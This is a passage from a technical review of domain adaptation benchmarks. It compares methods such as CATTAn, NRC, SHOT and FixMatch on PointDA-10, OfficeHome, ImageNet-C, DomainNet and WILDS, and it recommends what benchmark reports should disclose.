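CATTAn's 2.8-point average lead over TENT+ on PointDA-10 comes entirely from tasks whose targets are computer-made 3D models. It beat TENT+ by 6.2 points on ModelNet→ShapeNet and by 6.1 on ScanNet→ModelNet. On the two tasks that go from 3D models to real scans, it scored 0.5 and 0.3 points lower than TENT+, which can't be seen from the average.

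The class-balance loss may be part of the reason. Adding it to TENT raised accuracy by 4.4 points on ScanNet→ModelNet but lowered it by 1.0 point on ShapeNet→ScanNet. This is consistent with ModelNet's test set being nearly balanced and ScanNet's having a surplus of chairs.

Difficulty alone doesn't predict where CATTAn helps. On OfficeHome, its lead over TENT+ averages 3.0 points with Product or Real-World as the target, 1.8 with Art and 1.3 with Clipart, the hardest of the four. On ImageNet-C, the lead is 11.5 points for impulse noise (4.7% accuracy without adaptation) and 0.7 points for brightness (55.6%).

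Averaging the five leads would hide even more. The average would be about 3.1 points, but half of the total would come from ImageNet-C, where much of the difference may be due to the likelihood-ratio loss and a weak baseline.

### NRC on images and point clouds

NRC, the source-free method that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a useful comparison because they tested it on both images and point clouds. For each target example, NRC finds the nearest neighbours among the other target features and trains the model to agree with their predictions. Neighbours get full weight if the relation is mutual, meaning each example is among the other's nearest neighbours. Non-mutual neighbours and neighbours of neighbours get a tenth of that weight. On OfficeHome, weighting all nearest neighbours equally gave 69.1%. Giving mutual neighbours more weight raised this to 71.1%, and adding neighbours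 of neighbours raised it to 72.2%.

On PointDA-10, NRC averaged 52.6%, almost 4 points above PointDAN, which trains on source data as well as target data. But NRC did worse on both tasks with real scans as the target, scoring 25.8% against PointDAN's 33.0% from ModelNet and 26.9% against 33.9% from ShapeNet. As with CATTAn, the average was higher without any improvement on scans.

Yang and colleagues did not use ImageNet-C or DomainNet in 2021. *Trust your Good Friends* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later added a DomainNet test with several sources, and Yu and colleagues ran NRC on ImageNet-C. The table compares NRC with SHOT on all five benchmarks. The SHOT score for DomainNet is calculated from the published difference.

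| Benchmark | SHOT (%) | NRC (%) | Difference | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 88.6 | 89.4 | +0.8 | Yang and colleagues, 2021 |
| OfficeHome | 71.8 | 72.2 | +0.4 | Yang and colleagues, 2021 |
| DomainNet, several sources | 46.2 | 47.3 | +1.1 | Yang and colleagues, 2023 |
| PointDA-10 | 53.1 | 52.6 | −0.5 | Jiang and colleagues, 2024 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 45.1 | 32.1 | −13.0 | Yu and colleagues, 2023 |

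SHOT and NRC are almost equal on four benchmarks, but SHOT is far ahead on ImageNet-C. A likely reason is that neighbours' predicted labels are unreliable when most initial predictions are wrong. On OfficeHome's Art→Real-World task, about 75% of nearest neighbours had the correct predicted label before adaptation. On ImageNet-C, the source model is right only 18% of the time. PLUE, which also corrects labels using neighbours, scored just 18.9% there. The test may be somewhat unfair to NRC, since Yu and colleagues chose each method's settings on Gaussian noise alone and kept them for the other 14 corruptions.

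A method that ranks high on images can also rank low on point clouds. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, an image method called CREL comes second on OfficeHome with 75.5%, but last among the source-free methods on PointDA-10 with 43.4%. The researchers had to rebuild CREL's objective for point clouds, so part of the drop may come from that change.

### Shifts that models meet in use

The WILDS benchmark collects shifts from practical applications. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight WILDS datasets and tested whether existing methods could use them. To check their code, they also ran the methods on one DomainNet task, Real→Sketch.

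Three of the datasets involve image classification. In Camelyon17, a model looks for tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. In FMoW, it identifies land use in satellite images taken in later years, and the score is its accuracy in the worst region. In iWildCam, it identifies the animals in pictures from new camera traps, and the score is macro F1, which combines missed and false detections for each species and averages the results over species.

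| Method | DomainNet, Real→Sketch | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on source data | 35.9 | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 33.6 | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 |
| DANN | 39.4 | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 36.1 | 67.7 | 33.7 | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 50.2 | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 39.7 | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 38.2 | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |

FixMatch predicts a label from a lightly altered image and trains the model to give a heavily altered copy the same label. It gained 14.3 points on DomainNet and lost 11.0 on Camelyon17. DANN and Pseudo-Label also helped on DomainNet and hurt performance on Camelyon17. Only Noisy Student and SwAV did well on both. Noisy Student finishes training one model before using its predictions as labels for the next, while SwAV first trains on the unlabelled images without predicting labels for them. Sagawa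 and colleagues suspect that FixMatch's performance suffers because it updates its predicted labels from the start of training, when many are wrong.

On iWildCam, no method beat ordinary training. The unlabelled images came from cameras outside the test set, so the methods could not adapt to the test cameras directly. On FMoW, the methods did have target images, but the best one closed only about an eighth of the gap between ordinary training and a model that also trained on the hidden labels of those images, which scored 58.7%.

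The comparison with DomainNet is imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues chose the DomainNet settings using target labels, following common practice, but the WILDS settings using labels from a separate validation domain. The DomainNet model had ImageNet pretraining and the Camelyon17 model had none. Results on Camelyon17 also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for ordinary training and 4.9 for FixMatch. These differences could explain part of the reversal, but the inference is still unsound, because a developer who picked FixMatch for its DomainNet score would face the same differences in a real hospital.

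*Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (2022) provides a second test, adaptation between parts of the world, using two photograph collections. On Dollar Street, the source-only model reached 54.7% and the target-supervised model 67.7%, and the best method gained 4.1 points. On GeoYFCC, the same two kinds of model reached 42.9% and 56.8%, and the best gain was 2.3 points. On *GeoNet* (2023), a larger set of geographic tests, most methods handled the shift poorly and many scored below the source-only model. Balancing the classes still left a gap of 12.9 points on its place-recognition part, so class frequencies were not the whole problem. Surroundings can also differ, as with animals that look much the same everywhere but appear in different habitats and weather.

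These studies are several years old, and newer methods do better on WILDS. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports gains on both WILDS and DomainNet. Its method beats an earlier CLIP-based method on iWildCam by 2.1 points with a large version of CLIP and by 5.1 with a smaller one. One method can therefore do well on both kinds of test, but the older results show that success on DomainNet doesn't guarantee success on WILDS, which is a reason to run both.

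The third premise is therefore only partly true. Gains on ImageNet-C carried over to photographs with real blur, though they were smaller, and hardly carried over at all to photographs of French shopfronts. A benchmark score is good evidence of how a method will handle shifts that closely resemble those in the benchmark, but only weak evidence for other shifts.

### What all five leave out

In the standard versions of the five benchmarks, every target object belongs to a class that the model was trained to recognise. Jiang and colleagues also tested their method on an open-set version of OfficeHome. They sorted the target images into two groups by prediction entropy and treated the higher-entropy group as unknown objects. Their method averaged 77.3%, compared with 72.8% for SHOT and 65.3% without adaptation. But because the sorting always forms two groups, it will label some images as unknown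 even when the target contains no new classes, so a user would first have to know that new classes were present.

The target domains also stay fixed, whereas conditions change when a system is in use. Longer streams such as CCC, or the ten rounds of ImageNet-C corruptions in *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026), partly address this. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) notes that most evaluations still cover tens of shifts at most, while a system in long use could meet hundreds or thousands, including gradual, sudden and cyclical ones. The survey also recommends limits on memory, energy and computing time.

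All five benchmarks score only the target domain, so they also miss any loss of accuracy on the source domain after adaptation. This loss matters because a camera system adapted to fog must still work on clear days. Thopalli and colleagues found that CATTAn's alignment lowers accuracy on source images because it applies a correction they don't need. They compared predictions from several versions of the alignment and switched it off for images where the versions disagreed, which recovered the lost accuracy on OfficeHome.

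None of the five benchmarks isolates misleading cues. Waterbirds is designed to do this. Most of its training pictures show water birds over water and land birds over land, so a model can learn to recognise the background and then fail on the exceptions. Some recent papers add such tests to the older benchmarks. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses ImageNet-C, OfficeHome, Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, and *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) uses ImageNet-C, Waterbirds and Colored MNIST. Other papers test only changes in picture style. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses Office-31, OfficeHome, VisDA and DomainNet-126, with no corruptions or point clouds.

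Finally, every task in the five benchmarks is classification. WILDS includes a task in which a model estimates the wealth of an area from a satellite image, scored by the correlation with the true values. Ordinary training reached 0.49, while CORAL reached 0.36, DANN 0.33 and FixMatch 0.30, even though these three methods had unlabelled images of the target countries. On another task, finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields, Pseudo-Label lowered accuracy from 50.5% to 42.7%. Many adaptation methods can't run on such tasks without changes. For example, two of CATTAn's three loss terms act on class probabilities, which a model that predicts a single number doesn't produce.

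### What a report on all five should hold fixed and disclose

Within each benchmark, all methods need the same source model and protocol. If researchers restrict which layers a method may change, they should also report its result without the restriction, as the two SHOT scores on OfficeHome illustrate.

A method should keep the same settings across benchmarks, or the same rule for choosing them. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends choosing settings on ImageNet-C's four development corruptions and then keeping them for other datasets. This would be a demanding test of generality, though the choice of which parameters to adapt may have to depend on the network. The same paper finds that convolutional networks do best when only the normalisation parameters adapt, and vision transformers when all parameters do. CATTAn partly met this standard by using the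 same weight for its likelihood-ratio loss in all experiments and setting the number of directions, d, with a formula that doesn't use labels. For other settings, Thopalli and colleagues held out 10% of the data where a benchmark had no validation set, but they don't specify which domain that data came from or whether they used its labels. For this reason, Cygert and colleagues ask every paper to state its selection rule.

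The four image benchmarks can share one backbone, but PointDA-10 needs a different one because its inputs are point clouds. If DomainNet needs a newer network, running that network on OfficeHome too would separate the effect of the dataset from that of the features. The report should also name the pretraining data and anything the method stores from the source domain.

Readers also need to know which version of each dataset the researchers used and, for ImageNet-C, the severity levels, the order of the corruptions and when they reset the model.

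Results should include accuracy before and after adaptation for every task, the number of tasks that got worse and, for PointDA-10, class-average accuracy. Without these details, a summary can claim too much. Sutradhar and colleagues describe their results on OfficeHome, Office-31 and Office-Caltech as evidence of strong "domain-invariant learning", but their average beats the best rival only on OfficeHome. Repeated runs should use different seeds. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs that all use the seed 2024, so the standard deviation can't measure how much the results depend on the seed.

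Each new part of a method also needs its own comparison on every benchmark. For CATTAn, that would mean testing a version with the other two losses but no alignment. The five benchmarks have 69 tasks in Thopalli and colleagues' set-up, so three seeds would take 207 extra adaptation runs, all starting from existing source models.
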